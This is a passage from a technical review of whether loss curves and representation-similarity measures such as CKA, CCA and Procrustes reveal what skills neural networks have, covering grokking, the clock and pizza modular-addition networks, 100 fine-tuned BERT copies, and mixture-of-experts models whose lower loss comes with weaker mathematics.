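⟨b, ∇L(x; θₜ)⟩ · ⟨b, θₜ₊₁ − θₜ⟩

The first factor is how steeply the loss on token x changes in direction b, and the second is how far the parameters moved in that direction. If the slope is −5 and the movement is 0.02, the movement lowered the token's loss by about 0.1 nats. A smaller term corrects for curvature.

For addition, one of the two main directions separated the thousands digit from the rest. The other produced a group in which 90% of tokens involved a carry. The table compares POLCA with plain loss curves and with an older method that splits the loss by individual parameter. The last column counts groups whose breakthrough came after step 1,000, when the average loss had levelled off.

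| Curves grouped | Highest share of carries in any group | Groups with a late breakthrough |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | 51% | 0% |
| Change in loss | 52% | 0% |
| Loss split by parameter | 79% | 2% |
| Loss split by direction (POLCA) | 97% | 36% |

The middle column somewhat favours POLCA, which makes separate groups for each direction and so has more chances to produce a pure group than grouping the plain loss curves, which produced only two groups. A late breakthrough in one direction also may not change the model's answers, because movement in other directions can offset it.

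The researchers then applied POLCA to a 40-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. In 22 of the 26 usable directions, at least one group fit a simple grammatical pattern, such as commas that close a parenthetical phrase. In one direction, loss on nouns that rename something just mentioned moved opposite to loss on similar nouns in lists, much like the cancellation in zero-sum learning. Kangaslahti and colleagues labelled these groups from the predicted token and the three before it, so a skill that depends on distant text would be hard to recognise. The patterns they found are small grammatical habits, and researchers would still need a behavioural probe to find out whether a group corresponds to a capability that matters.

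### Grokking: progress before the loss falls

Held-out loss can also stay high while a skill is developing. In grokking, a small network trained on a task such as modular addition (addition that wraps around, like hours on a clock) first memorises its training examples and fails on new ones. After much more training, it suddenly succeeds on new examples. Nanda and colleagues analysed such a network in 2023 and found that it had been building a general method for adding numbers well before its held-out loss dropped, so someone watching only that loss would have seen no reason to continue training. The loss dropped suddenly as the network discarded its memorised answers.

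*From Copying to Composition* (Yang, Guo et al., 2026) reports a similar delay in a large language model, measured in accuracy instead of loss. The prompts define made-up word endings, such as "-or" for big, "-um" for one and "-nak" for many. After seeing "zud-or-um" for one big zud, the model must give the form for many big wugs. The right answer is "wug-or-nak", but a model that copies the nearest example would answer "wug-or-um". The researchers blocked the model's attention to parts of the prompt to measure which part influenced the choice more.

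In OLMo-2-7B, the requested word "many" became more influential than the nearest example between 336 and 630 billion training tokens. Accuracy on a four-choice test did not pass chance until about 1.5 trillion tokens, and the model could not write the correct form unaided until about 3.6 trillion. Most other models that learned the task showed the same order. When the researchers trained a model directly on the task, accuracy improved at the same time as this shift in influence or before it.

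## Equal scores from different internal solutions, and whether comparing representations reveals them

The networks that labelled handwritten characters could get the right answer by copying the label from the input or recalling it from memory, and a single network moved from one method to the other during training. Networks that differ only in their seeds can also learn different methods and still reach nearly the same score. Comparing their internal activations might reveal the difference without anyone having to guess what it is.

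### One hundred copies of BERT

*BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019), an early study of language models, showed how much models with the same score can differ. McCoy, Min and Linzen fine-tuned BERT, a model Google released in 2018, 100 times to judge whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. Every copy started from the same pre-trained BERT and saw the same examples. Only the order of the examples and the starting weights of a small classifier on top varied.

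On 9,815 held-out examples, every copy had an accuracy between 83.6% and 84.8%. On average, two copies gave the same label to 93.1% of the examples.

The researchers then used a second test set, HANS, which targets likely shortcuts. One is to assume that a sentence implies any other sentence made from its words, so "the nurse called the pilot" would imply "the pilot called the nurse". The table gives percentage accuracy on sentences where this assumption is wrong.

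| Type of sentence | Example of a false implication | Lowest | Mean | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | The nurse called the pilot → The pilot called the nurse | 0 | 19 | 66 |
| Preposition | The guest near the cook saw the waiters → The waiters saw the cook | 4 | 41 | 76 |
| Relative clause | The nurses saw the pilot who the cook called → The pilot saw the cook | 9 | 33 | 67 |
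| Conjunction | The cooks saw the pilot and the nurse → The pilot saw the nurse | 12 | 45 | 72 |
| Passive | The pilot was called by the nurse → The pilot called the nurse | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| All five types | | 5 | 28 | 55 |

Guessing would score 50% and following the word-overlap rule would score 0%, so even the best copy was only slightly better than chance overall. Every copy scored at least 93% on similar sentences where the rule gives the right answer.

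McCoy and colleagues suggest that training can end at many solutions that fit the data equally well, and that small random differences decide which one a copy reaches. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) cites later support for this from Juneja and colleagues, who studied the loss landscape, which gives the loss for every possible setting of a network's weights. They found that the copies that did relatively well on the word-overlap sentences lie in a different low-loss region from the copies that failed.

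### Two ways to add on a clock face

Different solutions don't always lead to different behaviour. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) studied small transformers trained on addition modulo 59. Many reached 100% accuracy on held-out sums, but the researchers concluded that they used at least two algorithms.

Both algorithms first place the numbers around a circle. On a 12-hour clock, each number t has the angle 30° × t and the coordinates (cos 30t°, sin 30t°). For example, 9 + 5 is 14, which is 2 on the clock. The number 9 is at 270°, or (0, −1), and 5 is at 150°, or (−0.87, 0.5).

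The "clock" algorithm adds the angles. It does this by multiplying coordinates:

cos(x + y) = cos x · cos y − sin x · sin y = 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5

sin(x + y) = sin x · cos y + cos x · sin y = (−1) × (−0.87) + 0 × 0.5 = 0.87

The point (0.5, 0.87) is at 60°, the position of 2.

The "pizza" algorithm averages the two points instead, which gives (−0.43, −0.25). This midpoint is inside the circle, at an angle of 210°. Doubling the angle gives 420°, which is again 60°. The network can double it approximately without multiplying anything, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t and absolute values are easy for an ordinary network layer to compute. For the midpoint (x, y), one version of the calculation is

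α = |x| − |y| = 0.18

β = (|x + y| − |x − y|) / √2 = 0.35

The point (α, β) is at about 63°, and the nearest number is still 2.

The pizza algorithm can't add two numbers that are opposite each other on the circle, because their midpoint is the centre, which has no angle. On a clock face, for example, 1 and 7 have the same midpoint as 2 and 8, although their sums are 8 and 10. With 59 numbers, no two are exactly opposite, but some pairs come close. The networks compensate by using several circles with the numbers in different orders, so a pair that is nearly opposite on one circle is closer together on another.

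This weakness leaves a trace in the outputs. Let w be the angle between successive numbers. The score that each algorithm gives to a possible answer c is

clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

For the right answer, the second cosine in the pizza formula equals 1, so the score depends only on how far apart a and b are. The clock formula always gives the right answer a score of 1. Zhong and colleagues used this difference and a second one to sort the networks. The table compares a typical network of each kind.

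| Measurement | Constant attention ("pizza") | Learned attention ("clock") |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity: how similarly small changes to the two inputs affect the output | 99.4% | 33.4% |
| Distance irrelevance: how much the right answer's score varies among pairs with the same a − b, relative to all pairs | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy with only three circles kept | 91.4% | 100% |

The researchers also kept only one circle at a time in the network with constant attention and compared its outputs with both formulas. The pizza formula explained 99% of the variation and the clock formula 75%. With only the most important circle, accuracy fell to 32.8%, and the network got every sum wrong for certain values of a − b. These results are stronger evidence than the shape of the embeddings, which was a circle in both networks, because they come from altering the network and observing the effect.

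Learned attention can multiply its inputs, which the clock algorithm requires. When Zhong and colleagues gradually replaced learned attention with constant attention, the networks switched fairly abruptly from the clock algorithm to the pizza algorithm. Wider networks needed more attention to use the clock algorithm. These results cover a minority of the networks, because only 34% of the one-layer transformers with perfect accuracy had circular embeddings. The researchers did not work out how the others added.

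### One algorithm or two?

Two studies from 2025 dispute the split between clock and pizza networks. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that both carry out the same general procedure and differ only in the details. They compare this procedure to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. For example, a remainder of 3 after division by 7 narrows a number below 91 to 3, 10, 17 and so on, and a remainder of 10 after division by 13 then leaves only 10. Each circle in the networks similarly narrows the answer to a set of numbers that are close together on that circle, and the right answer is the one that appears in every set.

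Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, looked more closely at the layer after attention, where the two algorithms should differ. They model the input to each neuron there as

cos(θₐ + φ) + cos(θ_b + φ′)

where θₐ and θ_b are the angles of the two numbers, and φ and φ′ are fixed for each neuron. If φ = φ′, this equals

(cos θₐ + cos θ_b) · cos φ − (sin θₐ + sin θ_b) · sin φ

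The expressions in brackets are twice the coordinates of the midpoint, so the layer contains the pizza algorithm's average. The midpoints for every pair of numbers fill a disc when plotted. If φ and φ′ are unrelated, the points form a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut. The clock algorithm would produce a circle.

The researchers distinguished these shapes in hundreds of trained networks by counting their holes with a method from topology. Most networks had a disc in this layer, whether their attention was constant or learned. They also found a disc in the clock network that Zhong's team had released. A network that received the two numbers side by side, without adding their embeddings, formed a torus.

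Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues recalculated Zhong's two measures for their own networks and still found differences between constant and learned attention. For distance irrelevance, the gap between the two designs' distributions was only 0.21, compared with 1.25 between the two most different designs. For gradient symmetricity, it was 0.78, compared with a largest gap of 1.35. They also found that a few neurons in the networks with learned attention multiply their inputs, which may explain the difference. The evidence therefore favours a difference of degree over two separate algorithms, at least for this task. It also shows that whether two networks count as having the same solution depends on which layer researchers examine and how much detail they include.

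### Scoring the similarity of two networks

Few tasks are simple enough for researchers to work out a network's algorithm by hand. A more general approach is to score how similar a layer's activations are in two networks given the same inputs.

A common measure is linear centred kernel alignment (CKA). Let A be a table with one row for each neuron in the first network and one column for each input, and let B be the same for the second. After subtracting each neuron's average,

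CKA(A, B) = ‖ABᵀ‖² / (‖AAᵀ‖ · ‖BBᵀ‖)

where ‖M‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of M. A value of 1 means that the two sets of activations are the same apart from a rotation and a change of overall scale. A value of 0 means that no neuron in one network is correlated with any neuron in the other.

Suppose each of three networks has two neurons in a layer and sees four pictures.

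| Picture | Network A | Network B | Network C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large dog | 3, 1 | 3, 0 | 3, 10 |
| Small dog | 3, −1 | 3, 0 | 3, −10 |
| Large cat | −3, 1 | −3, 0 | −3, 10 |
| Small cat | −3, −1 | −3, 0 | −3, −10 |

In A, the first neuron indicates the species and the second indicates the size. B has no information about size. C has the same information as A, but its second neuron is ten times as active. If C's next layer gives that neuron a tenth of the weight it has in A, A and C produce identical outputs for every picture.

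For A and B, the only nonzero entry of ABᵀ is 3 × 3 added over four pictures, or 36. AAᵀ has 36 and 4 on its diagonal, and BBᵀ has 36 and 0, so

CKA(A, B) = 36² / (√(36² + 4²) × 36) ≈ 0.99

For A and C, the same calculation gives 0.20. By this measure, A is almost identical to the network that cannot distinguish a large dog from a small one and very different from the network that computes the same function as A.

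Other measures treat the example differently. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds weighted sums of neurons in one network that correlate with weighted sums in the other, and ignores how active the neurons are. Orthogonal Procrustes distance is the sum of the squared differences that remain after rotating one set of activations to fit the other as closely as possible. If both sets are first scaled to the same total size, the distance ranges from 0 (identical) to 2.

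| Measure | A and B: size missing | A and C: same function |
|---|---|---|
| CKA (higher = more alike) | 0.99 | 0.20 |
| Average correlation in CCA (higher = more alike) | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Procrustes distance (lower = more alike) | 0.10 | 0.85 |

CCA gives the most useful result here, but only because the example has no noise. In a real network, many weak patterns of activity are accidental, and CCA can weight them as heavily as the important ones.

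Two further methods are common in neuroscience. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) tabulates how similar a network's activations are for each pair of inputs, then compares the tables for two networks. Linear predictivity measures how well a weighted sum of one network's activations predicts the other's. Unlike CKA, its score can depend on which network is used to predict the other. In the example, A predicts all of the variation in B, but B predicts only 90% of the variation in A.

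### The same function with different representations, and the reverse

Network C is a simple case of a general result. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, analysed networks with two layers of weights and no other operations, so that the output is W₂W₁x. For any invertible matrix Q,

(W₂Q⁻¹)(QW₁)x = W₂W₁x

Multiplying the first layer's weights by an invertible matrix Q and the second layer's by its inverse changes the hidden activations but not the output. Researchers used this freedom to arrange a network's hidden activations in the shape of an elephant while it still solved its task perfectly.

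They did something similar with a nonlinear network that recognises handwritten digits. They altered its activations for 1,024 training images so that a plot of those activations looked like two elephants. The network's answers on the whole training set stayed the same.

Similar representations can also support different functions. If two networks have identical hidden activations, their CKA is exactly 1, even if the next layer of one uses the animal's size and the next layer of the other ignores it. Braun and colleagues compared many task solutions, some that computed the same function and some that computed different ones. How well one network's activations predicted another's depended mainly on whether the networks carried task-irrelevant information, and much less on whether they computed the same function.

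These results show which solutions are possible, not which ones training usually finds. The researchers therefore asked what might push networks towards a common representation. Low error on new data does not, because many different representations give exactly the same outputs. Robustness to noise in the inputs does not either. Robustness to noise in the weights does, since for suitably scaled noise, the expected loss rises with

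‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖²

where X contains the training inputs. Keeping this sum small rules out a network like C. Its second neuron is so active that a small error in the weight that reads it would have a large effect on the output. All the solutions with the smallest possible sum have the same activations apart from a rotation, so RSA gives the same result for any two of them.

Training that starts from small weights or penalises large ones tends to favour such solutions. This may be why similarity measures often give sensible results on ordinary networks. But a developer can't conclude that two networks have different abilities just because their representations differ.

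The same caution applies to linear probes. Braun and colleagues trained a linear decoder on a network's activations, then changed the weights step by step without changing the outputs. The decoder's accuracy fell quickly. A probe trained on one network or checkpoint may therefore fail on another that arranges the same information differently.

### Which differences the measures detect

Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, tested the measures on real language models. They first removed information from BERT's last layer by deleting principal components (directions in the activations, ranked by how much the activations vary along them), starting with the lowest-ranked. They continued until the damaged layer differed more from the original than two BERT models with different seeds differ from each other.

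| Measure | Components deleted before the damage stood out | Accuracy of a linear probe for sentiment by then |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 97% | 63% |
| Orthogonal Procrustes | about 85% | 70% |
| Weighted version of CCA | about 55% | 75% |

The probe began at 80%, and guessing would score 50%, so the probe had lost more than half of its advantage over guessing before the damage changed CKA by more than an ordinary difference between seeds does. As in the dogs and cats example, the strongest directions dominate the score, and the weaker ones can contain useful information.

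The weighted version of CCA was the most sensitive to deletion but had the opposite fault of being too sensitive to the random seed. By this measure, the seventh layer of a BERT model was less similar to the seventh layer of a BERT model with a different seed than to any other layer of its own model. A measure this sensitive to the seed will often give false positives.

Ding and colleagues then compared the 100 copies of BERT from McCoy's study. They took the copy with the highest accuracy on sentences where the word-overlap rule fails and measured how much every other copy's activations differed from its own. The rank correlation between this difference and the gap in accuracy was 0.57 for weighted CCA, 0.55 for Procrustes and 0.46 for CKA, averaged over BERT's 12 layers.

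The activations came from ordinary sentences like those in the training data, so the measures detected part of a hidden difference without using any of the sentences that expose it. But the researchers needed the results on the exposing sentences to choose the reference copy. They explain that a poor copy would be a bad reference because it may differ from good copies, and even more from other poor copies that make different mistakes.

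The measures did much worse when the models differed in their original training as well as in fine-tuning. Among 100 smaller BERT models, the correlation with accuracy was 0.20 to 0.24 on a test of antonyms and 0.03 to 0.12 on a test of numerical reasoning. Among 100 image classifiers tested on blurred or otherwise corrupted pictures, the correlation was at most 0.06. One possible reason is that accuracy varied less in these groups than among the original copies, so there was less for the measures to detect.

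A later benchmark, *ReSi* (2024), tests similarity measures in two ways. The first, which resembles the method of Ding and colleagues, checks whether networks with more similar representations also have more similar accuracy or predictions. The second trains each group of networks differently and checks whether a measure rates networks as more alike within a group than across groups. The second test avoids the problem that two networks can have the same accuracy for different reasons.

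### How much solutions vary

How similar we should expect two networks to look depends on how they were trained. In *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy Across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, Huang and Rajan (2026) studied 3,400 recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time. The four tasks included remembering a value during a delay and tracking a position from a series of movements. The researchers trained each network until its training error fell to a fixed level for the task, then compared networks with different random seeds.

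They compared the networks' weights, how their activity changed over time, and how they responded to sequences twice as long as those in training. The table shows how four changes affected the similarity between networks.

| Change | Activity over time | Weights | Responses to longer sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harder task | More alike | Less alike | More alike |
| Training that changes the initial features more | More alike | Less alike | Less alike |
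| Larger network | More alike | More alike | More alike |
| Penalty that favours sparse or low-rank weights | More alike | More alike | More alike |

The second row matters most for inferring abilities from representations. When training changed the networks more, their activity became more alike, but their behaviour on longer sequences became less alike. Huang and Rajan suggest that such networks fit the training task so closely that small changes in the input affect them more.

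*Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (2021) reports that recurrent networks learned several types of solution for each task. The differences between types became clearer when the networks had to extrapolate, and features of their activity only partly predicted which type a network had.

A task can have several solutions even when networks trained from different seeds agree. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) describes training new networks with a penalty on activity that can be predicted from earlier networks. The new networks solved the same tasks in ways that ordinary training had not found, and some did better under difficult new conditions. A group of similar networks may therefore all lack an ability that another solution would provide.

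### Noise, sample size and alignment

The training data can also change how alike networks look. In *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks*, Umar and Laio (2026) trained pairs of identical networks on separate samples from the same source. They called two representations aligned if inputs that are close together in one tend to be close in the other.

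For a simple linear network, they could calculate the alignment exactly. Let S be the signal-to-noise ratio of the training data and α the number of training examples divided by the number of input features. When α is greater than 1, the correlation between the two learned representations is

ρ = S / (S + 1/(α − 1))

With twice as many examples as features, ρ is 0.5 if S = 1 and 0.83 if S = 5. With only 10% more examples than features, ρ is 0.33 even if S = 5. It falls to zero when the numbers of examples and features are equal, where the network has just enough freedom to fit every training example, including the noise. With fewer examples than features, alignment rises again and then falls.

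Alignment and error did not always change together. With more examples than features, a stronger signal made the networks more alike but left their error on new data unchanged. With far fewer examples than features, a stronger signal made the networks more alike but increased their error. Umar and Laio found similar patterns in nonlinear networks. In image classifiers, wrong labels in the training data reduced alignment, which was again lowest near the point where the network could only just fit its training data.

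They also compared a linear with a nonlinear network on a task where the true rule was linear. As expected, the linear network usually had lower error. But closeness in the nonlinear network's representation predicted closeness in the linear network's better than the reverse, so by this measure the nonlinear network had the more informative representation. CKA could not have shown this difference because it gives the same number in both directions.

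### When a comparison can show that a capability is absent

A low similarity score is weak evidence that a network lacks a capability, because the network may implement it differently or may have learned from noisier data. To interpret the score, researchers need several reference networks that are known to have the capability and were trained with different seeds on similar data. Comparing these would show how much such networks normally differ. A network well outside that range is worth testing further, but it could still have learned an unfamiliar solution that works.

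A high similarity score between two models' representations is not enough to show that both have the skill. The information one model lacks may lie in a direction along which activations vary little, so its absence barely affects the score, or a later layer may ignore information that is present. Researchers can reduce the first risk by comparing activations only on inputs that differ in the relevant way, such as pairs of sentences with the subject and object swapped. But they must then know which skill they are looking for, which removes much of the advantage over a behavioural probe.

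In one situation, activations can prove that a network lacks a skill. If two inputs need different answers but produce identical activations throughout a layer, and no connection bypasses that layer, the later layers can't distinguish them. This is why Network B can't distinguish large dogs from small ones. In real networks, the activations usually differ slightly, and researchers have to find out whether the difference carries the necessary information. If a linear probe fails to find that information, the network may still store it in a form the probe can't read.

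If a network contains the information, only a causal test can show whether the network uses it, as with the location probe on the shortest-paths taxi model. Keeping only one circle in the modular-addition networks was also a causal test.

Another option is model stitching, which connects the early layers of one network to the later layers of another. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* applies it to McCoy's copies of BERT to locate where the poor ones fail. If a poor copy handles swapped subjects and objects correctly once it receives activations from a good copy's early layers, its own early layers are probably at fault. If it still fails, the fault may be in its later layers, or the two halves may be incompatible. Stitching the same good layers to another good copy would help distinguish these explanations, but researchers would first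 have to test the copies' behaviour to know which are good.

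## Choosing between language models by loss: when equal loss means equal capability

Developers usually choose a language model's design by training many small models and using the design with the lowest held-out loss for the large one, assuming that it will also be the most capable. This is safe if models with the same loss have the same skills. Evidence from thousands of models supports that assumption under certain conditions, but other experiments contradict it.

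### One curve for each training set

In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) studied how a model's average loss on held-out web text relates to its loss on the correct answers to benchmark questions. They measured both losses for more than 6,000 checkpoints. Some came from Llama-style transformers and Mamba models that they trained themselves, with 59 to 420 million parameters, and others came from published models with up to 20 billion.

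For each set-up, the points lay close to a curve of the form

L_test ≈ K · (L_val − E_val)^κ + E_test

L_val is the loss on held-out text, and L_test is the loss on the correct answers. E_val and E_test are the lowest values these losses could reach with unlimited parameters and data, and K and κ are fitted numbers. The fit was weaker early in training, when losses were high.

The researchers then changed one part of the set-up, trained new models and checked whether these fell on the old curve or formed a new one. To compare different tokenizers fairly, they measured loss per byte instead of per token.

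| What changed | Area between the old and new curves |
|---|---|
| Training data | 0.22 |
| Architecture | 0.02 |
| Model size | 0.02 |
| Context length | 0.02 |
| Optimiser settings | 0.02 |
| Tokenizer | 0.01 |

These areas span a range 2 bits per byte wide, so changing the training data moved the curve by about 0.11 bits per byte on average, and every other change moved it by about 0.01 or less.

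The next table compares Llama and Mamba models of about 420 million parameters, trained on 8 billion tokens. ARC-Easy contains school science questions. In HellaSwag, the model picks the most sensible continuation of a short description. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. The average also includes two other benchmarks.

| Training data | Model | Held-out loss, same source | ARC-Easy | HellaSwag | MMLU | Average of five benchmarks |
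|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | Mamba | 2.90 | 5.27 | 3.01 | 2.14 | 3.88 |
| FineWeb-Edu | Llama | 2.90 | 5.73 | 3.02 | 2.24 | 4.04 |
| The Pile | Mamba | 2.75 | 6.07 | 3.23 | 4.51 | 4.70 |
| The Pile | Llama | 2.75 | 5.96 | 3.26 | 4.46 | 4.68 |
| C4 | Mamba | 3.17 | 6.34 | 2.94 | 5.04 | 4.75 |
| C4 | Llama | 3.17 | 6.25 | 2.95 | 5.33 | 4.78 |

When trained on the same data, the two architectures have the same held-out loss and similar benchmark losses, although the two FineWeb-Edu models differ by 0.46 on ARC-Easy. Changing the training data more than doubles the loss on MMLU.

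These figures are losses on the correct answers, not the share of questions the models got right. A Mamba model trained on FineWeb-Edu never beat chance on ARC-Challenge, a harder set of science questions, yet its loss on the correct answers still followed the curve. Two models can therefore have nearly the same loss on the correct answers while both lack the skill.

Some published models were exceptions. Their curves differed noticeably from those of the researchers' own models, possibly because the published models use the same weights to read tokens in and to predict them. Mayilvahanan and colleagues also cite work by Saunshi and others in which models built up gradually from smaller ones had an unusual relation between perplexity and benchmark accuracy.

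### The perplexity-capability correspondence

In October 2026, Lourie, Cho and colleagues named this pattern the perplexity-capability correspondence in *Small-Scale Experiments* and based a method for designing models on it. In their version, models trained on the same data have the same capabilities if they have the same loss.

Each skill can be pictured as a curve plotted against loss. In this picture, the training data determines the curve's shape, the loss determines a model's position on it, and the model's design affects only how much computation it takes to reach that position. A design that reaches every loss with less computation is then the better choice for any skill, even one whose curve nobody can predict.

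They used the method to test whether the steps that keep a transformer's activations in a stable range should come before each layer's main operation (pre-norm) or after it (post-norm). They trained about 1,500 models with 4, 34 or 134 million parameters and randomly chosen settings. Before relying on loss, they plotted accuracy against it for several multiple-choice benchmarks and found that both designs followed the same trend. Pre-norm reached a given loss with less computation over the sizes they tested and was easier to tune, so they recommended it. Developers had already settled on pre-norm after nearly three years of research with larger models.

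In a broader comparison that included randomly chosen architectures, models with equal loss had a similar spread of scores on each benchmark. A given loss therefore corresponds to a range of likely scores.

The evidence comes from small models that had at most 268 million parameters and processed at most 1,024 tokens at a time, tested on six multiple-choice benchmarks. Such tests could easily miss a weakness like KDA's. This linear-attention model had a slightly lower total loss than a softmax model but was worse at recalling distant text.

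### Why only 39% of tasks are predictable

An earlier study, *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025), seems to point the other way. It re-examined Gadre and colleagues' results on 46 tasks. Only 18 of the tasks (39%) had scores that improved smoothly enough as loss fell to fit a simple formula. On the other 28, scores got worse, changed direction, jumped suddenly, varied too much or showed no trend.

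Models with equal loss can be equally capable even when it is hard to predict how a capability will change as loss falls. Suppose accuracy on some task is 40% at a loss of 3.0, 30% at 2.8 and 60% at 2.5. Extrapolating from the first two points would wrongly suggest that accuracy keeps falling, but all models with a loss of 2.8 could still score 30%.

The example does undermine the assumption that a lower loss always means more skill. A developer who chose the model with a loss of 2.8 over the one with a loss of 3.0 would get worse performance on this task. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, rely on something close to this assumption when they argue that cheaply trained models will approach the abilities of the best ones. They speculate that most capabilities improve steadily as loss falls, and the tasks on which scores worsened or changed direction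 are exceptions.

Some of the irregularity comes from the tests. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, changed direction in Gadre's results but improved smoothly in a second study, which used more answer choices and differed in other details. The second study showed no trend on the reading test BoolQ because its models covered too narrow a range of losses.

The comparison also depends on which held-out text is used to measure loss. Lourie, Hu and Cho compared models trained on two web collections, C4 and RedPajama. When they measured loss on C4 text, both groups followed the same curve on HellaSwag. When they measured it on computer code, the C4 models appeared much better at the same loss. On CoQA, a conversational question-answering benchmark, changing the held-out text reversed which collection looked better. Loss is therefore a poor way to choose between training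 sets, and *Small-Scale Experiments* explicitly excludes that use.

### A wrong copy with almost no loss

Veličković and colleagues prove that a transformer can get an answer wrong at almost no cost in loss. In their task, a model reads a string of 0s and 1s and has to write it out again. The theorem makes three main assumptions:

- The model is a transformer that reads from left to right and encodes position in one of the common ways.
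- It always writes the symbol it considers most probable.
- There is some endless string whose opening stretches it copies correctly at every length, giving each correct bit a probability above one half by at least a fixed margin.

Then, for every long enough stretch of that string, the model miscopies at least one other string of the same length, even though its loss on the two is nearly the same.

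The proof relies on an earlier result by Pasten and colleagues that such a transformer gives almost the same predictions for two long inputs if they differ in a small enough fraction of their symbols and end in the same symbol. Flipping one bit changes only a tiny fraction of a long string, so the model's predictions barely change. The model therefore writes out the original string and gets the flipped bit wrong.

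That mistake produces a large loss on its own bit, but the model's loss is an average over the whole string. If the string has 10,000 bits and the model gives the flipped bit a probability of 0.001, the mistake adds 6.91/10,000, or about 0.0007 nats, to the average. When the model copies the original with complete certainty, its loss on the wrong copy approaches zero as the strings get longer, and so does the training signal that could correct the mistake.

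Veličković and colleagues tested this with a small transformer and with Gemma 3 4B, an open Google model. They compared a string of zeros with the same string ending in a 1. As the strings grew longer, their losses converged, while the probability of copying the final 1 collapsed. The Gemma results were noisier, partly because the model sometimes predicted an early end to its answer.

The theorem guarantees at least one such string at each sufficiently large length, so a low loss on a long answer does not prove that the whole answer is right. A test that requires an exact match would catch the error. The theorem does not establish how often a user would meet such a string. It also compares one model's results on two inputs, so it does not show that two models with equal average loss differ in skill.

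### Accuracy and confidence

Loss can also favour the wrong model when there is only one token to predict, so averaging is not the whole problem. Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions. It is right on a fraction a of them and always gives its chosen answer a probability of c. Its loss is

L = −a ln c − (1 − a) ln(1 − c)

A model that is 70% accurate with a confidence of 0.70 has a loss of

0.7 × 0.357 + 0.3 × 1.204 = 0.61 nats

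A model that is 80% accurate with a confidence of 0.99 has a loss of

0.8 × 0.010 + 0.2 × 4.605 = 0.93 nats

Choosing by loss would mean choosing the less accurate model. The second model makes fewer mistakes, but its loss on each one is 4.6 nats, compared with 1.2 for the first. At a confidence of 0.99, the second model would need to be about 87% accurate to match the first model's loss.

Loss can also improve while accuracy falls. A model with 90% accuracy and a confidence of 0.60 has a loss of 0.55 nats. If further training raised its confidence to 0.80 but cut its accuracy to 80%, its loss would fall to 0.50 nats.

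At any given accuracy, loss is lowest when confidence equals accuracy. A developer can often bring the two closer by rescaling a model's outputs with a single number, which changes its probabilities but not the answers it ranks highest. Rescaling the 80% model's confidence from 0.99 to 0.80 would cut its loss from 0.93 to 0.50 nats, and loss would then rank the two models correctly. Choosing that number requires labelled examples similar to the questions the model will face.

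Veličković and colleagues show that loss can stop being a good guide to accuracy when the questions change. They trained a transformer to decide whether a string contains an odd number of 1s, using strings of up to 16 bits, and saved a checkpoint every 100 steps for 5,000 steps. On new strings of the same lengths, loss and accuracy had a correlation of −0.94, so checkpoints with lower loss were usually more accurate. On strings of 128 bits, the correlation was positive, and the most accurate checkpoint had one of the worst losses and was among the most confident.

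### More experts, lower loss, weaker mathematics

Mixture-of-experts models provide a more direct test of the correspondence between loss and capability, because researchers can change the architecture while keeping the training data the same. In an ordinary (dense) transformer, every token passes through the same large block of weights in each layer. A mixture-of-experts layer has many such blocks, called experts, and a small router that sends each token to the k experts with the highest scores. If k is 2, a layer with 256 experts needs about as much computation per token as one with 8, but it has far more parameters. The parameters that process a given token are called active parameters.

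*Mixture of Parrots* (Jelassi, Mohri et al., 2024) found that extra experts help with memory more than with reasoning. When models memorised a made-up phone book, a mixture-of-experts model with 42 million active parameters outperformed a dense model with ten times as many parameters. When models learned from a million examples to find the shortest path in a 50-node graph, adding experts helped little, while making the model wider helped consistently. The paper also proves that a one-layer model that is too narrow cannot decide whether a two-step path connects two nodes, however many experts it has.

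At the same validation perplexity, and therefore the same loss, mixture-of-experts language models were better than dense models at factual questions and about equally good at commonsense reasoning and mathematics. The mixture-of-experts models had 8 to 64 experts per layer and were trained on about 65 billion tokens.

In *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks*, Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues (2025) found that extra experts can make reasoning worse. They trained all the models on the same 125 billion tokens, about a quarter of them mathematical text. The layers had 8 to 256 experts, with 2 to 16 active at a time. Adding experts lowered both training and validation loss when the width and the number of active experts were fixed.

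Accuracy on HellaSwag and on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, rose as loss fell. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose at first but could then fall as loss kept falling. Among models with the same training loss, those that used more computation per token were better at reasoning.

Reasoning was best at an estimated 20 training tokens per parameter, or roughly 6 billion parameters in total for 125 billion tokens. Factual recall kept improving with larger models. Neither reinforcement learning after the main training nor extra computation when the models answered questions removed the difference.

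The problem did appear when Nakamura and colleagues computed the loss on only the answer tokens of the mathematics problems. As they added experts, this loss fell at first and then rose. The way accuracy turns probabilities into right and wrong answers cannot explain the rise. The models became worse at predicting the solutions while their predictions improved on average.

### Rising loss with rising accuracy

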